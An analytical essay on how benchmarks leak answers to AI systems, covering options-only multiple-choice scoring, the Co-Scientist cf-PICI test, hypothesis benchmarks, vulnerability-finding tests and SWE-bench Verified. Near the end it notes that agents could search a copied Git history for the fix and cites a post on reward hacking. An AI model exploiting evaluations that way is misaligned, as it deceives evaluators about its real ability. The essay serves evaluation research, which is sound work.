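In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) built a set of 820 paired multiple-choice questions. Both questions in a pair have the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but different right answers, so a model that ignores the question can do no better than chance. Twelve language models ranked in nearly the same order on this set as on the original questions, so clues in the options were not the main reason for any model's rank. The original scores could still have been too high, because the order would also stay the same if every model benefited equally from the clues.

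Using the options alone isn't always cheating. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) hid the questions from 12 newer models and read some of their written reasoning. Without them, GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science. Some strategies were shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out options that were false in themselves, or tried to work out the missing question. When they tried to work out the question, their guess meant the same as the real one in 83% of correct answers and 9% of wrong ones.

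Working out the question from four options takes some knowledge of science, which is what ARC is supposed to test. A high options-only score on ARC is therefore partly a sign of ability, although the models might have remembered a few questions from training, and their written reasoning may not reflect how they chose. The same argument doesn't work for ReXVQA, because someone who knows enough medicine to guess the answer still hasn't read the X-ray. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that even when the X-ray is provided, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model used it.

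### Clues that need both halves

A low score from a model that sees only part of each question doesn't prove that a test is sound. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed this by adding a code word to each sentence of the SNLI pairs. If the premise had code word A, then B in the hypothesis meant entailment, F meant contradiction and D meant neutral. Other code words in the premise had different combinations, so each code word appeared with all three labels. A model that sees only one sentence learns nothing about the label from its code word, but a model that sees both can get every pair right without understanding either sentence.

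Feng and colleagues also found a natural example. Their hypothesis-only model scored 70.1% on SNLI. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, which means it solved 15% of the pairs it had missed. In one of these pairs, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera". The model now correctly predicted contradiction, probably because children who face a camera in photo captions are usually smiling.

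### Repairs and their side effects

The most direct way to fix multiple-choice questions is to remove the options. Chandak and colleagues had models write their own answers and used a second model to compare each one with the reference answer. On a set of maths problems, this grading agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based check (0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while multiple-choice grading scored only 0.26. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, removing the options lowered models' scores by over 20%.

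But many questions, such as "Which of these is a mammal?", don't work without their options because they would have thousands of right answers. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half the questions, and the rest leaned more towards science and maths. Some models' rankings changed substantially. The researchers also didn't test whether a model could fool the grader with a vague answer or several answers at once. Removing the options also leaves any clues in the question itself, which matters for tests with images.

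Another repair is to delete the questions that models can answer from partial input, but Gururangan and colleagues warn that this can create new clues. If designers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word will appear mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a model can learn that pattern instead. Filtering also works only against the method used to filter. GoldenSwag, a corrected version of HellaSwag, lowered models' scores when they were prompted with the options alone. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the options, it scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

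Asadi and colleagues filtered more aggressively, deleting every question that any of three models answered correctly without the images. This removed 77% of MicroVQA and left 240 questions. Lucky guesses could account for much of that loss. On a five-option test, at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³).

With the images restored, the three models scored between 15.4% and 23.2% on the remaining questions, around the 20% expected from guessing. These scores don't establish that the models can't read microscope images at all, because the filter keeps questions whose text led all three models to a wrong answer. A model that combines text and image will do worse on those than on typical questions. The filter also keeps most questions with a wrong answer key. If 5% of the original 1,042 keys were wrong, those 52 questions could make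 up about a fifth of what was left. Asadi and colleagues say that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the three models.

Rewriting one option can sometimes remove the clue that lets a model answer without the question. One ARC question asked whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. A model shown only the options correctly chose the engine, because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When Balepur, Desai and Rudinger changed the engine to a gas stove, the model chose the bottle. Rewriting options keeps the question in the test, but someone has to find and fix each clue by hand.

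Pairing questions, as Balepur and Rudinger did, makes the options useless on their own. But few existing questions have a suitable partner, and their search through 7,611 questions produced only 820. For X-rays, designers would need to ask the same question about two images for which the correct answers differ.

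## Asking a system for a result the tester already has

A scientist with a finished but unpublished result can ask an AI system an open question about it. The question has no answer options to supply clues, and the system can't have memorised an unpublished answer. But the scientist still knows the answer when wording the question and choosing the background material.

The best-known test of this kind involved Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several language-model agents propose research hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. Tiago Costa, a structural biologist at Imperial College London, had first asked it how bacteria start passing DNA to each other by direct contact, which nobody knew. It returned five hypotheses. Costa recalls in *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, that checking even the top one would have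 taken months. His colleague José Penadés suggested asking a question they had already answered.

### How cf-PICIs spread

A phage is a virus that infects bacteria. It has a head full of DNA and a tail that latches on to a bacterium and injects the DNA. The tail determines which bacteria the phage can enter, often just one species.

Some stretches of bacterial DNA use parts of phages to travel between cells. One family, the capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), makes its own heads but no tails. O'Hare reports in *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* that cf-PICIs occur in more than 200 bacterial species and can spread genes for antibiotic resistance. It was unclear how they had reached so many species when each phage tail fits so few.

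When the cell bursts, the heads leave it without tails and can attach to loose tails from several different phages, including some that fit other species.

Penadés's group took years to see this because they assumed that anything leaving the cell was a complete particle. In one strain of *Klebsiella*, the element copied itself and packed its DNA into heads, but it never reached new cells. They thought the receiving bacteria were the problem, so they tried one strain after another. They found the explanation in *E. coli* that carried several dormant phages. When they deleted the phages one at a time, removing one of them stopped the transfer, although the element was still active. One phage was activating the element, and another was supplying the tails.

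The group kept the result secret while they applied for a patent. They asked Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs could exist in so many species, and after two days it returned five hypotheses. The top-ranked one was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages, which widens the range of bacteria they can enter. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his unpublished research. Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* reports that Google said it didn't.

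### What the testers supplied

Sources describe the system's input differently. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) says the system had "only minimal background information." Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* lists Costa's research question, introduction and reference list. A New Scientist article, reposted as Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, adds that the testers supplied a 2023 paper by the team on how cf-PICIs steal phage tails to spread. Levey's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* mentions web search, research papers, databases and private documents that people submitted by hand.

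These accounts can all be true. A question, an introduction and a few references are minimal in length, and the references could have included the 2023 paper. But a short input can still help a great deal, since "cf-PICIs steal phage tails" is already half of the top-ranked hypothesis.

Giving Co-Scientist the 2023 paper wasn't leakage if the claim is that the system can help a specialist. Any specialist would have the paper, and the system could probably have found it through web search.

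The introduction is more doubtful. Scientists usually write a paper's introduction after they know the result, so they include the facts that lead to it and leave out those that don't. If Costa's introduction came from the finished manuscript, it was a pre-curated feature, even if every sentence in it was public knowledge.

The wording of the question may have helped too. The group had been asking for years how cf-PICIs spread so widely, but in the laboratory they faced the more confusing problem of why packed DNA failed to reach new cells. A question about the range of species suggests looking at tails, because tails determine which species the DNA can enter. The failed *Klebsiella* transfers had led the group to focus mistakenly on the receiving bacteria.

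### What was left to infer

The table sets the facts that were public before the test beside the ones the team had discovered:

| Statement | Public before the test? | In Co-Scientist's first answer? |
|---|---|---|
| cf-PICIs occur in many species | Yes | It was part of the question |
| cf-PICIs make heads and take tails from phages | Yes | Yes |
| The tail determines which bacteria a particle can enter | Yes, for decades | Yes |
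| cf-PICIs use tails from different phages to reach more species | No | Yes, ranked first |
| The heads leave the cell without tails and pick them up outside | No | No |

The fourth statement follows fairly easily from the first three. If the tail determines the species, and an element that borrows tails is found in many species, the element probably borrows different tails.

The fourth statement depends on the fifth. If a head can take a tail only inside the cell where it was made, the tail has to come from a phage that infects that cell, and such a tail will usually fit only the same species. Penadés raised this gap with Co-Scientist in a second round, objecting that its hypothesis didn't explain how the particles formed, and he called the reply "crap".

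So Gottweis and colleagues overstate the match when they write that the hypothesis "precisely matched the primary discovery", because Co-Scientist had the conclusion but not the mechanism. It did make one other useful suggestion, to examine two proteins that connect the head to the tail. The team already knew from genetic experiments that these proteins decide which tails a head accepts.

### Whether the step was hard

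Penadés's descriptions of the result support both sides. He told New Scientist that "everything was already published, but in different bits," and said in the podcast that the system was mostly connecting the dots rather than thinking of something completely new. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) is more enthusiastic and calls AI a "creative engine".

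He also reports that the team gave the same input to other AI systems and that none found the answer. One proposed that cf-PICIs use a single kind of tail that works on several species. The proposal was sensible, but it would apply equally well to related elements that are less widespread.

According to the New Scientist article, some of the other systems failed even when they had the paper describing the answer. (In the podcast, Penadés remembers one system that found the team's preprint and still got the answer wrong.) A system that fails even when given the solution can't be used to judge how much the original input revealed, so the other systems' failure is weak evidence that the step was hard. The comparison is better evidence that Co-Scientist used its sources well by the standards of early 2025.

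The experts' failure is stronger evidence, since they knew all the public facts and missed the connection for years. Penadés blames their training, because everyone in the field "knew" that cells release complete particles. But Co-Scientist doesn't seem to have questioned that assumption. It proposed different tails without considering where the heads would meet them, and New Scientist suggests it may have missed the apparent limitation that had stopped the humans.

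Comparing two days with ten years is also unfair, because the ten years included the experiments that showed the answer was right. Still, an early suggestion to look at different tails could have saved Penadés's group a lot of time, since he says the rest went very quickly once they had the idea.

The test supports the claim that Co-Scientist once connected published facts in a way specialists had missed. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing quoted by Horizons, isn't surprised that an AI system can do this, but she points out that other scientists couldn't easily repeat the study without working with Google.

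### A second unpublished answer

Penadés's group ran the same kind of test with a question about plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria exchange. Phages pack DNA into their heads when it carries certain short sequences, so a phage could carry a plasmid that had one of these sequences. The group asked Co-Scientist why plasmids generally lack them.

The group's unpublished answer was that plasmids do better by not moving too much. Penadés says Co-Scientist's hypotheses were good but wrong. Most of the literature treats plasmids as selfish elements that spread whenever they can, so the system looked for something that blocked them, such as damage to the plasmid.

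The published facts about cf-PICIs led to the right answer once someone put them together. Penadés himself called cf-PICIs the "perfect system to test" because all the pieces were there. Most of the published work on plasmids led away from the right answer, much as Ptolemy's refraction tables would have led BACON to a quadratic. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the system succeeded on only one of them, and that was the one that made the news.

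He then told Co-Scientist that it was ignoring the possibility that plasmids aren't really selfish, and he was waiting for its reply at the time of the interview. If it then got the answer, it would be mostly because of the hint.

The alternative is to ask a question nobody has answered yet and run the experiment. Gottweis and colleagues did this for leukaemia drugs, but experts chose which of the system's candidates to test, so the success rates reflect both the system's choices and theirs. Oncologists picked five of 30 top-ranked candidates, and three of those stopped leukaemia cells from growing in the laboratory. From a separate list of drugs with no earlier evidence of working against the disease, experts picked three and one worked, though it was more potent against a non-cancerous control line than against two of the four leukaemia lines.

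People can also help the system beforehand in such experiments. Gary Peltz, who tested Co-Scientist on liver fibrosis, told PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* that his prompt was "carefully prepared" and specified both the area to study and the experimental methods. This helped by narrowing the search, although the prompt couldn't have contained the answer because nobody had it. Peltz's own choices provide a partial control, since neither of the two drugs he picked showed promise, while two of Co-Scientist's three did. But another scientist told New Scientist that all the drugs the system proposed were already well known to act against fibrosis.

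### Rebuilding what was known beforehand

Benchmark designers can run many tests like the cf-PICI one by taking finished papers and hiding the conclusions. *Before the Action* (2026) describes HypoArena, a set of 988 cases from six scientific and analytical fields. For each case, the designers rewrite an expert document as it might have looked before the conclusion was known, and the model must propose the hypothesis. They check that the rewritten text gives enough support for the hidden hypothesis without leaking it or including later information.

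The last two aims conflict. A text that passes both checks contains what the model needs to reach the answer but never states it. This makes the question fair, because a question without enough evidence has no right answer. But it also means somebody has already separated the useful facts from the rest, as with BACON's two columns. A scientist who is stuck doesn't know whether the available facts are enough.

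The ranking of the fifteen models tested depended partly on the scoring method. Directly comparing two models' hypotheses separated the models more clearly than scoring each hypothesis against a list of criteria.

*ProjectionBench* (Lew, Cao and Buehler, 2026) gives the model progressively more information as it generates hypotheses. The same graded-disclosure design would suit the cf-PICI question. Testers could ask the question alone, then add the introduction, then the 2023 paper, and finally the fact that heads leave the cell without tails. They would have to block web search, or the system might find the 2023 paper at the first stage. They would also need several runs at each stage, since a single success could be luck.

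### Background for predicting experiments

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues varied the background on a larger scale. They wrote 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology studies published after March 2025, too late for the tested models to have learned the results in training. Each question describes an experiment's setup and asks for the outcome. Experts also supplied background, in the form of earlier findings that might help. They wrote it with the published results in front of them, so it is a pre-curated feature.

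Without it, a model has to recall the relevant science. The models improved by about 3% on average when they had it, with gains ranging from 1.2% to 5.8%. If these are percentage points, the average gain is about 12 questions out of 405 and the smallest is about five. A gain of five questions could be chance for any one model, but Sehwag and colleagues report that the benefit was consistent.

When the models wrote their own background before answering, they usually did worse. When the researchers removed every fact that a model could already supply if asked directly, accuracy fell for nearly all models compared with the full background, so the gain came partly from reading things the models already knew.

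This suggests that the background does more than fill gaps in a model's knowledge. Part of the benefit may come from selection, because including a fact signals that it matters for this experiment. An expert who writes "tails determine which bacteria a phage can enter" beside a question about host range gives a model no new biology, but does show it that tails are relevant to the answer.

The gain was still small, possibly because most of the outcomes can't be worked out from background knowledge. The models were right between 14% and 26% of the time overall, and human experts about 20% of the time. The experts were right about 80% of the time on questions they judged predictable without running the experiment, and about 5% of the time on those they judged unpredictable. If every question belonged to one of those two groups, only about a fifth would be predictable. The cf-PICI question was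 unusual because public facts were enough to reach the top-ranked hypothesis.

Models also scored higher on multiple-choice questions than on questions that asked for an answer in words, and they scored lowest when they had to give a number. Lucky guesses explain some of the gap between multiple-choice questions and those answered in words.

The models in the study include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so the scores are out of date. Running the same questions on newer models wouldn't necessarily fix this, because those models may have been trained on the studies.

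### When someone else finds the patterns

In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) tested finding the relevant facts in raw data, a step that comes before the cf-PICI question. Their benchmark has 300 tasks. For each one, they wrote equations for a mechanism from a published paper, such as molecules gradually blocking the surface of a catalyst. They used the equations to calculate what would happen under experimental conditions taken from an unrelated real dataset, and added some noise. They replaced the original terminology so that an AI agent couldn't recognise the paper and recall its explanation.

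The agent analyses some of the data and writes an explanation in words. A separate language model, which sees the explanation but not the data, uses it to predict whether an outcome rises, falls or stays the same when one condition changes. The score is the share of correct predictions. This avoids the problem of judging whether an explanation "matches" the answer, which arose with Co-Scientist's top hypothesis.

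The best agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Explanation given to the predicting model | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 16.8% |
| A mismatched mechanism | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| The best agent's | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| The true mechanism, in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| The true mechanism, with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |

The last two rows show how high an explanation could score. Even when given the true mechanism in words, the predicting model gets 12 to 17% of the comparisons wrong, so measuring the agent against 100% overstates its shortfall.

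Agents using other models scored at most 34% on the hard tasks, less than a mismatched mechanism scored. The researchers defined a task as hard if simple trends, which look at one condition at a time, gave the wrong answer in at least six of ten comparisons. An agent that reported only those trends would therefore score 40% or less. Some agents failed to return a valid explanation for many tasks, and the researchers scored those tasks as if the explanation were blank.

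Xie and colleagues then tested two agents on 40 tasks with different kinds of help. In one version, the agents received a summary of how the outcome varied across conditions in the data they already had. Both agents' scores rose by 10 points, even though the summary contained no new observations. In another version, the agents got no summary and had to keep structured notes on their own findings. Their scores rose by only about 2 points, so better organisation probably doesn't explain most of the 10-point gain. The summaries gave the agents patterns they would otherwise have had to find themselves, just as giving a bug-finding model the faulty function spares it part of the search.

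Forty tasks is a small sample. In another comparison on 40 tasks, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent scored 47.1% on the easy ones, compared with 64.6% on the full set. The effect of the summaries is more reliable than that difference implies, because each agent attempted the same tasks with and without them, and the strong and weaker agents gained the same amount. Both agents still scored well below the true mechanism, so an agent given the patterns still has to work out what produces them.

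## Finding software flaws when the faulty function is handed over

Finding a security flaw in a large program takes search (deciding where in the code to look) and recognition (telling whether the code in view is faulty). A test that supplies the faulty function requires only recognition. In April 2026, this distinction became the main point of dispute over Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

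Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported on April 7, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. They used unknown flaws partly to rule out the possibility that the model had seen them in training. They gave the model a program's whole source code, a way to run the program, and a prompt that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. They had each copy of the model focus on a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked most likely to contain a flaw.

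A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues say this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could tell beforehand which run would succeed. A test that starts from the right function also relies on hindsight, because someone must already know where the flaw is.

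### Eight models and one function

AISLE, a firm that sells automated code scanning, replied within two days. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the firm's chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, tested eight small or cheap models on a 17-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview had found in another operating system, FreeBSD. He gave them the isolated function, explained what it did and which of its inputs came from outside, and asked them to assess its security. All eight found the flaw.

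The core of FreeBSD has about 35,000 source files, so naming the one with the flaw provides about 15 bits of information (log₂ 35,000). As with the pendulum columns, this figure overstates the help, here partly because a searcher who finds a different flaw has also succeeded. Still, Fort had done all of the searching before the models started.

Recognizing a flaw can be hard even when a model is given the faulty function. For the OpenBSD flaw, Fort added a hint about which behaviour of the code to consider, but only one of the eight models fully explained the flaw. Another model, which had found the FreeBSD flaw, classified the OpenBSD code as secure.

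### The same function after the repair

After Fort's post appeared, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the eight models a matched negative, the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a flaw. Fort called this a fair test and ran both versions through six models, three times each:

| Model | Faulty code, correct | Repaired code, correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
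| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 83% |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 50% |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 50% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 50% |
| All six | 18 of 18 | 6 of 18 | 67% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faulty and repaired code, here (100% + 33%) / 2, or about 67%. A program that reports a flaw in everything would score 50%, and three of the six models did no better.

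The original eight out of eight is therefore much weaker evidence than it seemed, because a model that reports a flaw whenever somebody asks would do as well as one that understands the function. The models did describe the right flaw in the faulty code, so they could evidently spot a risky operation, but most of them couldn't tell whether the code around it made it safe.

Isolating the function may also have made the repaired version harder to recognize as safe. Most of the false alarms came from a mistake about a definition in another file, which the models may not have seen. Fort says the repaired code would be safe either way, so a careful reader could still have reached the right answer from the function alone.

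False alarms matter more in a large program, where most code is sound. If a scanner with the six models' average success rates examined 100 functions, one of them faulty, it would raise one correct warning and about 66 false ones. A real scan would probably do better, because repaired functions resemble faulty ones more closely than most functions do.

Academic tests with matched negatives show the same weakness. *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) combines four AI agents that examine code for different kinds of problem. The system flagged 82.7% of faulty functions, a record for that benchmark, but it also flagged 85% of the repaired ones. Its balanced accuracy was about 49%, no better than chance. A stricter voting rule lowered the two rates to 37.7% and 35.3%, which reduced false alarms but did not make the system better at telling faulty code from repaired code. Rajan argues that missing a flaw is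 worse than raising a false alarm. That is often true, but the same reasoning would justify flagging every function.

A model can also give the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Beyond True or False* (2026) checked the explanations and found that fewer than 30% of responses gave correct reasoning about both versions of the same code.

### From the whole file to the function

On April 17 Semgrep, another firm that sells code scanning, published a small graded-disclosure test, *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models first the whole file that contained each flaw and then only the faulty function, with eight runs at each stage. Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs with the whole file, but when given only the function, it named at least two of the three components of the flaw's explanation every time.

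This table counts the runs in which a model's main finding was the right flaw, with at least two components for OpenBSD or at least part of the mechanism for FreeBSD:

| Model | OpenBSD, file | OpenBSD, function | FreeBSD, file | FreeBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
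| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| All five | 1 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 25 of 40 |

The counts come from Semgrep's run-by-run results, which differ by one run from its printed totals in four places. At least one of DeepSeek's six OpenBSD successes is doubtful, because the model described the flaw and then concluded that the code was safe.

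This is strong evidence that narrowing the code helps, because the models and the flaws stayed the same. It also undermines the firm's headline that no model finds either flaw "without extremely revealing hints", because three of the five models explained most of the OpenBSD flaw in nearly every run when given only the function.

Gemini has zeros for FreeBSD even though it named the right function in all eight function-only runs. Semgrep recorded no mechanism for any of those runs. Naming the right function is an achievement when the model has the whole file, but not when it has only that function, because any report of a flaw will then name the right one.

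The whole-file scores may understate the models' ability. If a model reported a flaw other than the target, the scoring counted it as a miss, even if the flaw was real. Eight runs are also too few to reliably detect occasional success, since a model that found the flaw one time in ten would miss it eight times in a row 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Anthropic's method relied on many runs, and its agents could check suspected flaws by running the program.

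Another firm, Vidoc, got results that differ from those of both Semgrep's OpenBSD stages. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles as small open models*, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the flaw in three out of three runs and GPT-5.4 in none. The prompts, the help given to the models or the grading must have differed, and a score of "three out of three" means little unless those details are known.

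### Who does the narrowing

Fort had described the original tests as "narrower probes" and their scores as an upper bound on how the models would perform in a fully autonomous scan. The defence was that a well-designed pipeline narrows the search before a model judges the code, as Anthropic's did by ranking files.

This is a reasonable defence of supplying one function if the claim is only about recognition. But a real pipeline would also send the model thousands of sound functions, which is why the matched negative matters so much. Such a pipeline also couldn't supply the OpenBSD hint unless somebody had thought to ask about that behaviour in every function.

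AISLE then built a scanner that narrows down the code itself. Fort's *System Over Model* describes how it feeds every file to a cheap model, asks for a security briefing and then for possible flaws, and has a model review each finding several times. Six models were each run in the scanner three times on the faulty version of the file with the FreeBSD flaw and three times on the repaired version. The scanner detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the faulty version and correctly reported no such flaw in 17 of 18 on the repaired one, a balanced accuracy of 83%.

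Only three models took part in both this test and the earlier one on the isolated function. Their results allow a fairer comparison:

| Test | Faulty code, correct | Repaired code, correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated function, single question | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 78% |
| Whole file, scanner | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 78% |

The scanner missed more flaws but raised fewer false alarms, so its balanced accuracy was unchanged. Matching the earlier score when given a whole file is still an improvement, since the file has 1,653 lines. However, the repaired file counted as correct if the scanner didn't report that particular flaw, whatever else it reported.

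The more important run covered all 35,000 FreeBSD files, without directions about where to look. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. Fort examined the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants and writes that "a number of these" were real, including some that FreeBSD's maintainers have confirmed. All the scans and tests together cost under $100. These flaws were new, so the models couldn't have remembered them or been given a hint by someone who knew the answer. The run is good evidence that cheap models can search for flaws, but without a count of the false findings, it doesn't show how efficiently they do it.

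In *System Over Model, Tested* (clearbluejar), a practitioner who sells a course on such methods reran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two models that fit on a consumer graphics card. One model, Gemma 4 31B, produced 30 findings that survived review. The practitioner read all 30 and found one real defect, which wasn't the flaw Mythos Preview had found. But in 17 repeat scans of the file containing the Mythos Preview flaw, Gemma caught it every time, so the single miss had been misleading.

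An extra stage checked whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw and cut the 30 findings to five. It also kept the known flaw when clearbluejar supplied that flaw separately. But clearbluejar designed the stage after reading the false alarms and already knew which flaw it had to keep, so the stage needs testing on other code.

Every firm in this dispute had a commercial interest in it. AISLE, which argues that the system matters more than the model, sells a system; Semgrep, which advises filtering code before a model reads it, sells filters; and Anthropic sells the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review, concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws rose sharply after Mythos Preview appeared, but so did spending on finding them. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery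 is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws matter.

That fits the results on the repaired function, where the models differed far more than on the faulty one. It also suggests why running the program is so useful. AISLE's models could only read the code, whereas Carlini and colleagues used an automatic tool that detects memory errors as a program runs. They say that all 112 Firefox flaws they had reported with an earlier model were real.

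### Levels of help fixed in advance

Some security benchmarks define the help before anyone runs the test. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, collected 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects. An AI agent has to produce an input that crashes the faulty version of a program but not the repaired one, so the grading includes a matched negative. There are four levels of help:

| Level | What the agent receives |
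|---|---|
| 0 | The faulty program's source code |
| 1 | The code and a short description of the flaw |
| 2 | All of that and a record of where the program crashes |
| 3 | All of that, the repair and the repaired code |

Adding a description with a median length of 24 words nearly tripled GPT-4.1's score, from 3.5% of flaws reproduced at level 0 to 9.4% at level 1. The descriptions are pre-curated features because a language model wrote them from developers' notes on the repairs. Part of the increase may come from the grading, since an agent at level 0 may find a different flaw and get no credit.

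Level 1 is the usual setting, and scores on it have risen quickly. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security vendor depthfirst, puts the best early results at about 20% and Mythos Preview's at 83.1%, and says several companies now claim over 90%. But level 1 tests something closer to a developer's job of reproducing a problem from a bug report, not discovery. The description is a fair input for that job.

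In November 2026, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues tested small models on ten level-1 tasks in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*. In almost every run they examined, including failed ones, the model named the right function and the right cause. Success depended on whether the model could turn that explanation into a working input. García-Carrasco and colleagues avoided levels 2 and 3 because those "leak parts of the solution".

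Other benchmarks vary how much information they give agents. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives them anything from no guidance to a specified flaw. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) first gives them only a website's address, then identifies the faulty pages, and then the type of each flaw.

Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, compare the two extremes. In one setting, the agent receives an input that crashes the program and a log of the crash, and only has to repair the flaw. In the other, it receives just the code and has to find a flaw, demonstrate it and repair it:

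| Model | Flaw supplied | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.3% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% |

Opus 4.5 attempted 615 tasks and the newer models attempted 920. Shi and colleagues conclude that discovery is the bottleneck, and the gaps are large. But when the researchers removed the limit of $10 per task, the gap for Opus 4.6 halved, from 46 points to 23. Searching is expensive, so an agent that scores low under a budget may have run out of money before finding flaws it was able to find.

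Almost all of GPT-5.4's failures came before the repair. It triggered a crash in 67.9% of the tasks and completed nearly all of those. But triggering a crash requires both finding a flaw and building an input that reaches it, and the small models on CyberGym often failed to build the input even when they knew where the flaw was. The gap therefore can't measure search alone. The code-only score also accepts any real flaw. GPT-5.4 repaired the flaw the designers intended in only 22.2% of the tasks, so grading only against the known answer would have missed two thirds of its successes.

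By late 2026, AI systems could search very large programs for flaws without anyone telling them where the faulty code was. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on November 4, reports that one run of an autonomous pipeline found, confirmed and wrote patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, at a cost of $1.2 million.

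## SWE-bench Verified: solutions in the training data and tests that reject correct work

CyberGym tests agents on security flaws that developers have already fixed. SWE-bench, released in 2023, similarly uses ordinary bugs and feature requests that developers have already resolved, and the model must write the code to resolve them. In 2024, OpenAI worked with software engineers to select 500 SWE-bench problems. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became the usual measure of AI coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it because models had evidently seen some of the solutions and many of the tests rejected correct code.

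### How a repair becomes a test item

Each item starts from an issue, which is a bug report or request posted on an open-source project's page, and the change a developer later made to resolve it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how models are tested on these items. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the change, then writes its own change, which must pass every test in two hidden sets. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Tests in the second set pass on the old code and should still pass after the fix, so they catch damage to other features.

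One task is to make a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs show variables' type annotations. The developer who added this put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import the function by that name. The issue never mentions the name, so a model that does the same work in a function called something else fails because the tests can't start.

Each part of an item can go wrong in its own way:

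| Part of the item | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Issue text | It may describe the fix as well as the bug |
| Copy of the project | Its stored history may include the later fix |
| Original fix | It is public, so a model may have trained on it or may find it online |
| Hidden tests | They may require details of the original fix that the issue leaves out |

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the first problem from a newer benchmark. The instruction was to change the error handling around one named decryption function, which left the agent little to diagnose. Even an issue that doesn't mention the fix can be unusually helpful. *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025) argues that GitHub issues differ from the requests developers type to a chat assistant, and that scores based on them therefore overestimate what agents can do for those developers.

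The second problem comes from Git, which these projects use to store their code and every change made to it. If designers copy the whole record and set the files back to an earlier date, the copy still contains the fix, and an agent that can run commands can search for it. Jain notes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that SWE-bench has since removed later changes from its copies.

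### Tests written around one solution

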